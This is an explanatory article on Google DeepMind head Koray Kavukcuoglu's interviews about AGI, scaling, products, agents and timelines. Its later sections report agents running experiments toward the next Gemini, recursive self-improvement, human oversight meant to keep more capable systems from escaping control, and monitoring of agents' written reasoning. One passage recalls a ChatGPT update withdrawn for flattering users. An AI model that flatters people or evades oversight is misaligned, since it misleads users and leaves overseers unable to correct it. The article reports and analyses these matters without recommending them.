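# Koray Kavukcuoglu's public views on AGI timelines and the path to AGI

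## Kavukcuoglu's role at Google and the record of what he has said

Koray Kavukcuoglu is a Turkish-born computer scientist who has run Google DeepMind, Google's main artificial intelligence laboratory, since August 2026. He is also Google's Chief AI Architect and oversees Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose AI models. The laboratory's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for AGI, and people who use the term apply different standards. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and ran it before Kavukcuoglu, told Big Technology, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz's newsletter and podcast, that AGI must show "all the cognitive capabilities humans can". Someone with a looser standard could predict a much earlier date while agreeing with him about the technology.

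Kavukcuoglu has publicly discussed how near AGI is and how to build it mostly in interviews. He gave at least eight between May 2025 and November 2026, and during that time he rose from chief technology officer to head of the laboratory.

### Research career

Albergotti (2025), in *Google names new chief AI architect to advance developments*, describes Kavukcuoglu as a former aerospace engineer with a doctorate in computer science. He earned the doctorate at New York University under Yann LeCun, according to The American Bazaar. LeCun is a pioneer of neural networks, programs that learn by adjusting a very large number of internal weights. Kavukcuoglu joined DeepMind in 2012, before Google bought it, according to *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news agency Cailian Press on one of his later interviews. At DeepMind he founded the deep learning team, which produced the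 well-known systems DQN and WaveNet, according to Google's company profile, *Koray Kavukcuoglu*.

DQN (short for Deep Q-Network) learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen and the score. A neural network took in the last few frames and produced one number for each possible joystick action: an estimate of the total future score if the program took that action now. The program usually took the action with the highest number, and now and then a random one, so that it would stumble on moves it had not tried. Training then nudged each estimate towards the points the program had just won plus the network's best estimate for the screen that followed. In the usual notation that target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where γ is a discount slightly below one that makes distant points count for less. Nobody wrote the rules of any game into the program, and the same design coped with dozens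 of them, though each game needed its own training run. (That last point matters for AGI. The method was general; each trained player was not.)

WaveNet generates speech as a raw sound wave, with thousands of samples per second. For each sample, the network assigns a probability to every possible value, given the samples so far and the words of the script, then picks one and uses it as input for the next. Google used WaveNet for the voice of its Assistant. Gemini produces text piece by piece in much the same way. The American Bazaar also credits him with a part in IMPALA, a method for running the same kind of trial-and-error training as DQN on many machines at once.

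He went on to become vice president of research and then chief technology officer, the post he held when the interviews began. On 11 June 2025 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, also made him chief AI architect and a senior vice president reporting to Pichai, according to a memo reported by Reuters (2025). He stayed on as DeepMind's chief technology officer under Hassabis, and reported to both men for the next fourteen months. Pichai wanted him to "accelerate how we bring our world-leading models into our products", and the new job took him from London to California. *Google just moved its AI crown from London to California* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun calls him a great engineer who acquired rare research-management skills as he rose.

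### The change of leadership in August 2026

On 5 August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would hand over the daily running of Google DeepMind. Hassabis became its chair and chief scientist of Alphabet, while Kavukcuoglu took over as senior vice president, reporting only to Pichai. In messages to staff quoted in 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026), Pichai wrote that Kavukcuoglu's new remit covers Gemini model development, frontier AI research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Hassabis, who remains chief executive of the drug-discovery company Isomorphic Labs, wrote that he would continue to advise Kavukcuoglu and the other leads.

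Google and Hassabis present the change as Hassabis's own choice. Constantin reports that Hassabis had been handing Gemini and consumer AI over to Kavukcuoglu for about a year, and that he cares more about science than about running a technology company. A less flattering interpretation is that the lab was in trouble. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, also reported that the flagship model Gemini 3.5 Pro was months behind its June target. Five days later, Nolan (2026) made the critical case in her headline, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*.

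Kavukcuoglu inherited a depleted team. Constantin (2026) reported in *Google named the new boss of Gemini 4* that Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work alongside him, left on the day of the announcement to found a startup, Discovery Loop. Noam Shazeer, another Gemini co-lead, had already gone to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper had gone to Anthropic. Alphabet's shares fell about 5% on the news.

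Kavukcuoglu kept the architect's title, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Turkish engineer named to lead Google DeepMind*. It gives him a role in coordinating the chip, cloud and product teams and in settling their disputes over scarce resources, above all the AI chips that Google designs for itself. The *Financial Times* described this role in its interview of late November 2026, which the Emirati newspaper *Al Bayan* carried in Arabic as Morris's *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها* (2026). So when Kavukcuoglu says what it will take to build AGI, he is also describing, at least in part, how he means to allocate Google's computing power.

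The same job gives him reasons to sound confident. In August the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Gemini was finished and that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. According to Morris, Gemini researchers pinned the report up at their desks as motivation. By the end of November Google had released four new Gemini models in about 50 days. In October, Alphabet had lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day because its plan to spend up to $205 billion on AI in 2026 alarmed investors. Customers, recruits and shareholders all pay attention to what he says. His statements about AGI may still be sincere, but remarks that go against his interests, such as that a piece is missing or that nobody knows how to do something, probably deserve more weight than optimistic ones.

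### Terms that recur in the interviews

Scaling means improving a model by using more computing power, more data or a larger network, without a new idea. In the first stage of training, a language model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous collection, and training adjusts its weights slightly after each error. The average error falls fairly predictably as the network, the data and the computation grow together. A laboratory can therefore fit a curve to small training runs and estimate how well a much larger one will predict text before paying for it. The curve does not predict which skills the model will have at a given level of error, which is one reason people who accept the curve can still disagree about whether scaling alone leads to AGI.

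Post-training follows this first pass over large data and shapes how a model behaves and solves tasks. Developers show the model examples of good answers. They also let it attempt problems and reward the attempts that succeed, such as a computer program that passes its tests. The second technique is closely related to DQN's use of Atari scores, so Kavukcuoglu's early research is closer to his present job than its subject matter suggests.

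An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot without tools can only suggest a fix for a bug, while an agent opens the files, edits them, runs the program, reads the error message and tries again. Reliability is much harder to achieve over many steps because mistakes compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time and cannot correct its mistakes will finish a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). The ability to notice and fix errors is therefore very important.

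A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems that researchers use to score and compare models. Most claims of progress rest on benchmarks because they measure it with a number. But any fixed set covers far less than all cognitive tasks, and developers can train towards it, deliberately or not. A record score is evidence about AGI only to the extent that the problems resemble the other cognitive tasks people do.

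### The interviews, in order of date

- On 20 May 2025, as Google I/O (the company's annual developer conference) got under way, Kavukcuoglu spoke to Alex Kantrowitz for half an hour. The listing for Big Technology's *Google DeepMind CTO* (2025) gives the relative value of scale and new techniques as a main topic. He was still only chief technology officer.

- In November 2025, the month Google launched Gemini 3, he appeared on *Release Notes*, Google's own podcast for developers, with Logan Kilpatrick of Google as host.

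- Soon after that launch he gave the *Financial Times* an interview about his architect's role and progress towards AGI. Ben's Bites' *An interview with Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on his new role* names Melissa Heikkilä as the interviewer. The exact day is uncertain. OODA Loop, in a short notice of the interview, mentions that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already declared a "code red" over Gemini 3, which points to December 2025 or shortly afterwards.

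- At I/O in May 2026 he joined Dean and Vinyals for a conversation among Gemini's co-leads, at Google's own event. Within three months he was the only one of the three still at the company.

- In September 2026 he returned to *Release Notes*, now as head of the laboratory. Google lists the episode, on its promotional page Google's *Be in the know of what’s next*, under the subjects of frontier models, coding agents and building AGI.

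- On 23 September 2026 The Information, a subscription news site about the technology business, held its AI Agenda Live summit in San Francisco; the date comes from the advance listing by The Information (2026). Its founder and editor-in-chief, Jessica Lessin, interviewed him there about Google's AI strategy and about when autonomous systems will arrive. The site bills the video as The Information's *Koray Kavukcuoglu's First Interview Since Taking Over Google DeepMind*, which is right only if one leaves out Google's own podcast earlier that month.

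- On 19 November 2026 *Google DeepMind: The Podcast* released a 47-minute episode, "Gemini and the path to AGI", in which the mathematician Hannah Fry interviewed him. moon.fm (2026) carries the description, which lists the role of products in building AGI, the evolution of Gemini's architecture, and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). Fry had last talked with him seven years before, when DeepMind was still putting its effort into specialised systems such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

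- In late November 2026 he spoke to Stephen Morris of the *Financial Times*. *Al Bayan* published its Arabic version on 29 November, and Cailian Press followed with a Chinese report the next day.

Four of these eight come from Google: both *Release Notes* episodes, the conversation at I/O and the DeepMind podcast. Fry, the podcast's host, is a professor rather than a Google executive, but DeepMind makes the programme. The other four had independent hosts, who answer to their own outlets and had more reason to press him on a date or a setback.

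Unfortunately, the independent interviews are also harder to consult. Anyone can play the Google recordings and the Big Technology episode in full, but the *Financial Times* and The Information charge for access, so most people know those three interviews through other outlets' summaries. For example, telecomlive.in's *Google DeepMind CTO Koray Kavukcuoglu on AI capabilities* reports his view that the industry has no technical formula for AGI yet, mostly in the site's own words, with a partial quotation in the headline. The summary probably gets the gist right, but readers can't tell from it exactly how strongly he made the claim or how he qualified it.

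The late-November interview is easier to check because two outlets covered it separately, in different languages. They agree on the main points, including that Kavukcuoglu attributes the recent jump in Gemini's abilities partly to AI systems that improve themselves, and that Google will not give up human oversight entirely. But neither account is a full transcript. Cailian Press reports that he called AI perhaps the most important technology of our time, which *Al Bayan* leaves out. *Al Bayan* also wrongly says he was a senior vice president at DeepMind in 2012, the year he joined. He received that title much later. Any English wording taken from either account is translated back from Arabic or Chinese, so it can convey his position but not his exact words.

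## Interviews on scaling, new ideas and learning from users

### Scale, new techniques and Deep Think

By the spring of 2025, a fair number of people in the field suspected that the gains from scaling were running out. On stage at I/O that May, Kantrowitz asked Hassabis and Google co-founder Sergey Brin why so many smart people expected the gains to level off, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He also interviewed Kavukcuoglu about how much scale matters compared with new techniques, and what a new reasoning mode called Deep Think could add. Big Technology's description of the episode lists these topics but doesn't include Kavukcuoglu's answers.

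An answer in print comes from six months later, when Kilpatrick asked Kavukcuoglu on *Release Notes* what he made of the scaling debate. He replied that researchers were finding new ideas at every stage, from the data through to post-training, and that progress ultimately depends on ideas. Later in the conversation he called it a dangerous illusion to expect breakthroughs from scaling up or from smoother processes alone. He didn't say how far scale could go without new ideas. Wallstreetcn's *How can Gemini turn the tide?* (2025) carries the whole conversation in a translation made with AI help, so it is a decent guide to his positions and a poor one to his phrasing. (At one point it has him praising "network coding", apparently a garbled version of vibe coding, where a person describes a program in plain language and the model writes it.)

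Kavukcuoglu gave one example of a problem that needs a new idea. Google wants a single model that produces both text and images, and Kilpatrick asked what stood in the way. Kavukcuoglu said that a model learns from what it outputs, and that Gemini's learning signal came mainly from text and code. Images are harder, he said, because every pixel has to look right and the picture also has to make sense as a whole. He was sure that one model could eventually do both, but only once someone found the right innovation.

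Jack Rae, who worked on Gemini's reasoning, described an older case in a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, a developers' conference. In the 2000s, Google's language models were tables of how often short word sequences occurred, compiled from trillions of words, and they powered speech recognition and translation. More data kept improving them, but the tables grew exponentially with the length of the sequence. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion possible pairs and 125 trillion possible triples. No realistic amount of scaling would have let those models take a whole page into account, and the field moved on to neural networks. Rae's lesson was to find the resource that limits a system and change the system to get around that limit.

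For Deep Think, the limiting resource is the computation a model spends on a question before it answers. A language model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each fragment of text it produces. If it has to give its answer straight away, a hard problem gets no more work than an easy one. Reasoning at answer time changes this in stages:

1. The model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Each step becomes part of its input, so later steps can build on earlier ones.
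2. It makes several attempts at the same problem. Because there is some randomness in how it picks each fragment, the attempts can follow different routes.
3. It compares the attempts, checks them where it can, and drops or combines them.
4. It gives the user the answer that held up best.

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. In its first attempt, it subtracts the 50 even numbers and the 20 multiples of 5 and gets 30. This removes the 10 multiples of 10 twice, so in its second attempt it adds them back and gets 40. In its third, it counts the numbers ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9, which are four in every ten, and again gets 40. The model can also test the methods on the numbers 1 to 10, where the right answer is 4 (1, 3, 7 and 9). The first method gives 10 − 5 − 2 = 3, so the model rejects it and answers 40.

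If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.3 and eight attempts, that is about 94%. If p is zero, extra attempts don't help. In practice the gain is smaller than the formula predicts, because attempts by the same model tend to make the same mistakes and the model still has to pick the good one. If six of eight attempts had made the double-counting slip, a simple vote would have chosen 30.

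Google DeepMind describes Deep Think as a specialised mode on top of Gemini Pro for complex multi-step reasoning and mathematical proof. It falls partly on both sides of Kantrowitz's question. Teaching a model to use extra thinking time well took new techniques, but those techniques also created another use for computing power, since eight attempts need about eight times as much as one. So somebody who says that AGI needs new ideas may also be saying that it needs much more hardware.

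### Building AGI through products

In the November 2025 episode of *Release Notes*, which Google titled "This Is How We Are Going to Build AGI", "this" means putting models into products and learning from the people who use them. Kilpatrick asked how much complexity the new architect's job added, now that Kavukcuoglu had to get Gemini into products across Google as well as develop it. Kavukcuoglu answered that both tasks have the same aim, because Google will reach AGI only through its products and close contact with users. He added that his own people are technologists, not product experts, so they supply the models and work with the teams who know the products. Kilpatrick responded that Google was building AGI together with its customers rather than purely in a lab.

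In this argument, model releases and research form a loop. Google releases a model, and people try it on tasks that its developers would never have thought to test. The model fails at some of them, and researchers make the common failures targets for the next round of work. The improved model then attracts harder and more varied requests, and it fails at some of these in new ways. Kavukcuoglu welcomes the growing difficulty because he thinks it drives the building of intelligence. T-VINE's *Turkish AI pioneer Koray Kavukcuoglu takes the helm at Google DeepMind* also reports the other half of the loop, in which researchers turn breakthroughs into tools that huge numbers of people use.

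His main example was Antigravity, Google's coding tool for agents, which launched alongside Gemini 3. He said that the Antigravity team joined the release process late but that its feedback in the last two or three weeks was important. Google's AI features in search also supplied a lot of feedback. He didn't name a particular fault that either product exposed, so listeners can't judge the size of the effect. Wallstreetcn wrote in its introduction that user data now flows directly into training, but in the conversation itself Kavukcuoglu spoke only of signals and feedback, which could equally mean that engineers read user complaints.

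Kavukcuoglu gave better evidence when Kilpatrick asked why Gemini had been strong from its first version at handling images and sound together with text, but had come late to agents and tool use. He said nobody had planned it that way. He linked it to how closely the team worked with real users, since closer contact helped it understand what people needed. Gemini's researchers had come from writing papers, and they were slow to see the importance of agents and tool use, which matter mostly to people trying to get work done. This explanation came in hindsight, and rival laboratories may simply have bet on coding earlier. But he was admitting a weakness, and his explanation fits his theory.

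The same theory explains his priorities for Gemini. He put following instructions first, since a model should do what the user asked rather than what it thinks the user should have asked. He put working well in many languages second. He conceded that neither looks like the frontier of knowledge, but people who can't communicate with a model won't give its developers useful feedback. Kilpatrick added that a colleague had found Gemini 3 Pro excellent in languages where earlier versions had been poor.

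On the more technical side he wanted better tool use and better code. He called tools a multiplier of intelligence, because a model can use existing tools in the middle of its reasoning and can also write new ones for itself. His case for code was about reach: nearly everything that happens on a laptop is software, so a model that programs well can help people who have never programmed. He thought Gemini 3 already met the needs of 90% to 95% of developers, and that agents and coding had the most exciting room for improvement. (He offered no source for the percentage, and it is hard to see how anyone would measure it.)

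### Benchmarks and engineering

Kavukcuoglu said that benchmarks help guide development even though products also show where a model fails, but that each benchmark is useful only for a while. Researchers write a benchmark when a task is hard. As models improve, it stops marking the frontier, and progress seems to stall for anyone who watches only that score. His example was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Models once scored in the 20s and had room to climb to the 90s, but by late 2025 few unsolved questions remained. Researchers then need a new test, and he argued that they can write a good one only when they are close enough to the frontier to see what comes next.

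Kilpatrick offered ARC-AGI-2, a set of grid puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples, as a test at the opposite stage. All models had started close to zero on it, and the latest Deep Think had passed 40%.

Kavukcuoglu said that benchmark scores never match real progress completely. He cares most about whether scientists, students, lawyers and engineers get more and more value from the models across many fields, with benchmarks helping to quantify it. This is a sensible measure for someone who wants useful models, but its drawback as a measure of AGI is that value to users also rises when a product gets cheaper, faster or easier to find, even if the model becomes no more general.

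He also described AI development as engineering, apparently referring to several of Google's practices. Google maintains one main line of Gemini models and runs its experiments around it, with a new model about every six months and an update every month and a half. Its teams design models for particular chips and plan the next chips around how the models are likely to develop. They check release candidates for safety and benchmark performance at the same time, and safety specialists work within the post-training team rather than joining at the end. His reason is that people can trust something well engineered to be robust.

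He was happiest with the example of competitions. When Google entered models in the International Mathematical Olympiad and the ICPC, a university programming contest, the team tried to improve what it already had, or to add only ideas compatible with it, despite the temptation to make something specially for the event. It did this so that the public could later use a model from the contest. Working on a shared product thus pushed researchers towards generality, whereas DQN had needed a separate training run for every game.

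### No recipe for AGI

The *Financial Times* interview came a few weeks after the podcast. Kavukcuoglu told Heikkilä, "We do not have… the recipe of how to build AGI," and introduced this as something really important to him. In the quotation as telecomlive.in relays it, his reason, that AGI is still research, appears in square brackets, so the wording is an editor's summary. The ellipsis marks omitted words, and it isn't clear whether "we" means Google or the whole field. telecomlive.in interprets it both ways.

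He had said much the same on the podcast, though its title seems to suggest otherwise. He said that he had never believed Google had the ultimate formula, that AGI was still distant, and that carrying out a plan mechanically wouldn't get there. He was also certain that the field would no longer be using today's language-model architecture in 20 years. He sees Gemini as the goal of building intelligence into Google's products, and the particular architecture matters less to him.

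The two statements are consistent if he thinks Google knows how to work but not what the finished system will look like. Drug developers similarly know how to run trials that will show whether a compound works, but this doesn't tell them which compound to make. The *Financial Times* interview seems to have combined the two ideas. OODA Loop's *Google’s Koray Kavukcuoglu* carries it under a heading about turning abstract AI thinking into user-friendly products, and according to T-VINE, he stressed agents and learning from people's increasingly demanding uses.

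In Wallstreetcn's translation, Kavukcuoglu calls products the only way to AGI, and then calls them the path Google has chosen. The second claim is reasonable, but the first is hard to defend because, without a known recipe for AGI, he can't rule out reaching it another way.

### What user feedback can miss

DeepMind's history also counts against the strong version. AlphaGo and DQN had no customers. In the olympiad work, researchers chose the goal because it was hard, and the public got the model afterwards. User feedback is very good for finding common failures, such as ignored instructions or clumsy Turkish, but probably much worse for finding abilities that a model lacks altogether. People mostly bring a model the tasks they think it might manage, and those who find it useless for their work stop asking. A laboratory that sets its priorities by user requests is therefore relying on a sample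 already shaped by what its current model can do.

Feedback can also reward the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter people, and later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. Google also faces commercial pressure. If better shopping advice brings in money this quarter and a new way of learning might do so in five years, user signals will favour the shopping advice.

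Kilpatrick came close to raising this objection when he asked how DeepMind balances open-ended science against scaling up Gemini. He mentioned Gemini Diffusion, an experimental model that starts from noise and refines a whole block of text, whereas ordinary models write from left to right. Kavukcuoglu replied in general terms that the biggest risk to Gemini is running out of innovation, and that the Gemini project may itself be too restrictive for some ideas. He wants Google DeepMind and Google Research to explore widely outside it, together with academic researchers, and to bring back what works. He drew this lesson from the rise of large language models, when DeepMind was a leading laboratory but had invested too little in some areas.

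That answer is reasonable, and with it he gives up the claim that learning from users is enough. If some necessary ideas can't develop inside Gemini, a lot depends on what share of its computing power and good researchers Google assigns to work that has no users yet. He gave no figure for that share, which has been largely his decision since August 2026.

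## Interviews on agents and AI that helps build AI

On the day in May 2026 when Google launched Gemini 3.5 Flash at I/O, Logan Kilpatrick sat down with four leaders of the Gemini project: Kavukcuoglu, Jeff Dean, Noam Shazeer and Oriol Vinyals. Much of the talk was reminiscence, but near the end Kilpatrick asked for predictions that they could be wrong about a year later. One answer was that models would be helping to improve Gemini itself. Kavukcuoglu is the only one of the four still at Google, so he is the one left to make it come true. (Dean and Vinyals did not go alone: Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, also names Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat among the founders of their startup.)

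*Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*, a copyedited transcript published by The Transcript Desk, has unreliable speaker names. It attributes a joke about the merger of Google's two AI laboratories first to Kavukcuoglu and, a few minutes later, to Vinyals. It attributes another joke, about having twins, first to Vinyals and then to Shazeer. A remark can therefore safely be attributed to Kavukcuoglu only where the conversation identifies him, for example where Kilpatrick has just addressed him by name. Only Google's recording can show who made the other remarks.

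### Unused capacity and world models

A remark attributed to Kavukcuoglu holds that current models are not much bigger than those of three or four years ago, yet each generation has more skills and information. He concluded that the models still have a huge amount of unused capacity, which would matter a good deal for AGI if true, and he expected major innovations that get more out of the existing architecture. Six months earlier, he was certain that this architecture would be gone in 20 years. The two views are compatible, since an architecture can improve for years before it is replaced.

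Vinyals supplied the best evidence, which is that Google's small, fast Flash models have repeatedly beaten the larger Pro models of the previous generation. One technique behind this is distillation, in which a small model trains on the probability a large model gives to every possible next word, not only on the word that actually came next. If the large model gives "sofa" 60% and "couch" 35%, the small one learns from a single example that the two words are nearly interchangeable. But Google doesn't publish the sizes of its models, so outsiders can't check how much of the improvement happened at constant size.

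Spare capacity also doesn't help until someone finds a way to fill it. Shazeer thought that models learn about a thousand times less efficiently than people, since a person might hear a billion words in a lifetime and a model trains on trillions. Someone, Kavukcuoglu according to the transcript, objected that evolution has already pre-trained us. Shazeer answered that our source code is quite small. He has a point, because the human genome's roughly three billion letters take up only about 750 megabytes at two bits each. But evolution tried an enormous number of genomes to find this one, and the genome's size doesn't measure that search.

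The comments on world models can be attributed to Kavukcuoglu with more confidence, because Kilpatrick addressed the question to him by name. A world model can predict or simulate how a physical scene will unfold. Kavukcuoglu said that it has to understand dynamics, physics and appearance. He said simulation is critical because it lets developers see whether the model has understood the scene, and because the model can "roll forward" possible futures and base its decisions on them. For example, a robot that has to take a box from a stack could simulate pulling out the bottom one, see the stack fall, and take the top one instead.

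In its new model Omni, Google trains Gemini's understanding of text together with the video generation of an earlier model, Veo. Kavukcuoglu hoped that progress on either would help the other. Kilpatrick asked whether Omni incorporates much of Genie, DeepMind's research on world models, but didn't get a yes or a no. By November Kavukcuoglu was more cautious. Schock (2026) writes in *Deepmind*, a German report on that month's podcast, that Kavukcuoglu conceded models can make flows and collisions look right without understanding the physics exactly. An agent that planned with such simulations would sometimes make mistakes that look plausible.

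### The prediction for 2027

Asked about the following year's I/O, Kavukcuoglu named self-learning, according to the transcript. He said models were getting better at acting as agents and Gemini's developers already used them to write code for research. He expected the developers to rely on them more and more until, "at least at the experimental level", the models were improving various components of Gemini. By 2027, he said, Google would "definitely be on that path and likely talking about the results". Dean went further, expecting models and agents to generate significant components of Google's models, with its researchers guiding them. Kilpatrick gave the example of a researcher who now asks a colleague to try an experiment and report back next week, but in future would ask the model instead.

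Kilpatrick also asked whether self-learning was the same as continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training. Kavukcuoglu answered that the two are related, and for some people the same. However, one can happen without the other. An agent that discovers a cheaper way to train the next Gemini may not learn anything itself. A model that remembers how one customer likes her reports laid out is learning continually, but it isn't helping to build AI.

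The transcript attributes two other remarks on continual learning to Kavukcuoglu, but both may be someone else's, so neither is a sound basis for crediting him with a view on the subject. In one, the speaker is disappointed by slow progress on continual learning and on looser, more organic architectures. This was quite possibly Dean, because Kavukcuoglu later says that Dean has always had a vision of a more flexible and fluid kind of model. In the other, the speaker hopes for a model that learns by updating a knowledge base, without changing its weights. He begins by saying that it is hard to disagree with the prediction about self-improvement, which would be odd for Kavukcuoglu to say if he had just made that prediction.

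### One speed-up or many

Recursive self-improvement means AI that helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI. People use the term both for tools that assist human researchers and for a system that needs no researchers. Hassabis made a similar distinction in the same month as the I/O conversation. According to Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026), he called what laboratories were seeing "soft self-improvement" because coding agents were making engineers much more productive, but systems were not yet getting better on their own.

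A hypothetical example shows why the "recursive" part matters. If a laboratory needs 12 months to develop a model, and that model makes all of the laboratory's work 20% faster, the next model takes 12 ÷ 1.2 = 10 months. Development time keeps falling after that only if each new model brings a further speed-up.

| Invented example: months per development cycle | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
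| One speed-up of 20%, then no more | 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Fading speed-ups of 20%, 10% and 5% | 12 | 10 | 9.1 | 8.7 |
| Compounding speed-ups of 20% each time | 12 | 10 | 8.3 | 6.9 |

In the compounding case, cycle n takes 12 × (5/6)^(n−1) months. The four cycles in the table add up to about 37 months, and the total never passes 12 ÷ (1 − 5/6) = 72 months, however many more follow. Taken literally, the pattern would fit infinitely many generations of models into six years, so it must eventually stop holding.

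Dean and Shazeer described one obstacle at I/O. Agents use tools built for people, and a much faster model still has to wait for those tools. In Shazeer's example, an agent on a 30-day task spends 29 and a half days waiting. Long training runs on a fixed number of chips have a similar effect. If agents can't shorten 60% of the original 12 months, no cycle can take less than 7.2 months, so the 6.9 months in the table isn't possible.

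All three rows start with 12 and 10, so neither a laboratory nor anyone watching it can tell from one speedup which row the laboratory is in.

### The September interviews

Kavukcuoglu returned to *Release Notes* at the start of September as head of the laboratory. Google describes the episode as his reflections on the path from DeepMind's early reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind DQN, to Gemini and AGI. Montti (2026), in *Google DeepMind Says Gemini Is Evolving From Chatbot To AI Agent*, took the main message to be that Gemini is moving beyond giving answers towards helping people get things done.

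Three weeks later, at The Information's summit, he was more specific about the near future. *Google Nears Release of Flagship Gemini 4 AI Model*, in The Information, reports him saying that Google was close to releasing its next flagship. According to *Google revela nuevas pistas sobre cuándo llega Gemini 4* (Erard, 2026), the model was already in post-training, and Google meant to release an early version as soon as possible and then improve it quickly. Kavukcuoglu gave no date but promised it well before the end of the year, and the first Gemini 4 model came out in October. With the model already in post-training, this was an easy forecast, so it is little evidence of how well he can predict five or ten years ahead.

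Erard also mentions that Gemini 4 was already powering Antigravity, the coding tool for agents, inside Google. This is one of the few concrete mechanisms of self-improvement in the record. Engineers can use a model they are still finishing to write code, including code that helps them finish it. Schock adds, citing The Information, that agents were already carrying out parts of model training under human supervision. Four months after I/O, Google had made some progress towards what Kavukcuoglu had predicted.

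He and Jessica Lessin also discussed when autonomous systems will arrive, according to The Information's description of the video. His answer is available only to subscribers, and neither Erard nor Schock reports a date.

### What agents were doing by November

moon.fm carries DeepMind's own description of the podcast of 19 November, which calls recursive self-improvement "the topic on everyone's mind". Kavukcuoglu told Fry that agents now control part of the computing power that Google sets aside for developing the next generations of Gemini. They use it to plan experiments, run them and evaluate the results. In a typical experiment of this sort, an agent might change the mix of training data, train a small model on it, compare the small model's error with that of the standard recipe, and use the result to decide what to try next. (That example is only an illustration, since the published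 summaries don't describe a particular experiment.)

He also said that full recursive self-improvement has not arrived. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* reports that he acknowledged the laboratory is still far from a complete cycle, in which a system develops one generation after another without people. Schock's wording is milder, closer to "not yet". Schock wrote his report with AI tools from a summary in The Decoder, a technology news site, and had not watched the recording, so the difference may not reflect anything Kavukcuoglu said. Another remark from the podcast fits the stronger wording. He described each Gemini generation as a hand-built one-off with no fixed scheme, while teams already work on its successors, which doesn't sound like an automated process.

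Ten days later, headlines about his *Financial Times* interview seemed to contradict this by crediting recursive self-improvement with Gemini's recent leap. The reports themselves make weaker claims. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) calls it "a major factor". Faridi (2026), in *Google DeepMind Chief Koray Kavukcuoglu Credits Recursive Self-Improvement*, calls it a significant one, and 羅 (2026), in *DeepMind主管 AI已助自身改良*, only links the gains to progress in the technique. When these reports explain the term, they describe AI helping researchers write code, design experiments, analyse test results and debug the next model.

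The two interviews are consistent. On the podcast he denied that Google has closed the loop, and in the *Financial Times* he credited a partial version of that loop with speeding up Gemini. The main uncertainty is how large a "major factor" is.

There are other explanations for at least some of the acceleration. Kavukcuoglu gave one to the *Financial Times*, saying that Google designs its own chips, builds its own data centres and puts its models into its own products, which he thinks helps it stay competitive. The number of releases is also a poor measure of research speed. According to 羅, Carbon is for difficult work that needs long reasoning, Hydrogen is for quick everyday tasks, and Neon sits between them on ability and cost, so the four models released in about 50 days are partly versions of one generation. Erard also points out that Google had not updated its Pro line since Gemini 3.1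 in February. A laboratory clearing a backlog will look fast for a couple of months whether or not agents are helping. Kavukcuoglu has some reason to prefer the explanation he emphasised, because customers and investors can expect self-improvement to continue but would expect a backlog to run out.

羅 reports that Kavukcuoglu says Google will not completely withdraw human oversight, so that systems more capable than people don't escape control. Schock adds that DeepMind doesn't reward the agents' written reasoning during training, in the hope that people can rely on it to check what an agent plans to do before it acts.

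### How the May prediction has held up

By his own account, the prediction came true about six months early. Agents are running experiments for the next Gemini, the experimental level he spoke of, and he is talking about the results. Dean's stronger version, that models would generate significant components of other models, has not been publicly confirmed yet. Google also hasn't announced anything that would settle whether the hopes about continual learning will be met by May 2027.

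The prediction was fairly safe, however, because "on that path" is an easy standard to meet and Google had taken a first step a year earlier. In May 2025, Google DeepMind reported that its coding agent AlphaEvolve had sped up an important calculation in Gemini's training by 23%, which cut total training time by 1%.

The 2026 interviews include no figure like that 1%. Radar Digital notes that Google has disclosed neither the share of computing power that agents control nor how much of the recent gains came from automated research. The share of computing power alone wouldn't show how much agents contribute, because they could use a lot of chips on experiments that lead nowhere. It would be more useful to know how many of the changes in Gemini 4 began with an agent's experiment, and how much worse or more expensive the model would have been without them. A direct comparison of agents and people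 working on the same research problems would be better still.

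## What counts as AGI and when it will come, compared with Demis Hassabis

### A standard based on trust

In the November 2026 podcast, Kavukcuoglu told Hannah Fry that no benchmark will ever show that AGI has arrived. He thinks it begins when people trust everyday products enough to let those products make decisions for them. Both statements are The Decoder's paraphrases, and DeepMind's own description of the episode on moon.fm mentions neither trust nor benchmarks.

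His comments a year earlier about benchmarks losing their usefulness are the best guide to his reasons. A test for AGI would be especially hard to write, because whoever wrote it would have to list every ability that matters before any machine had them all.

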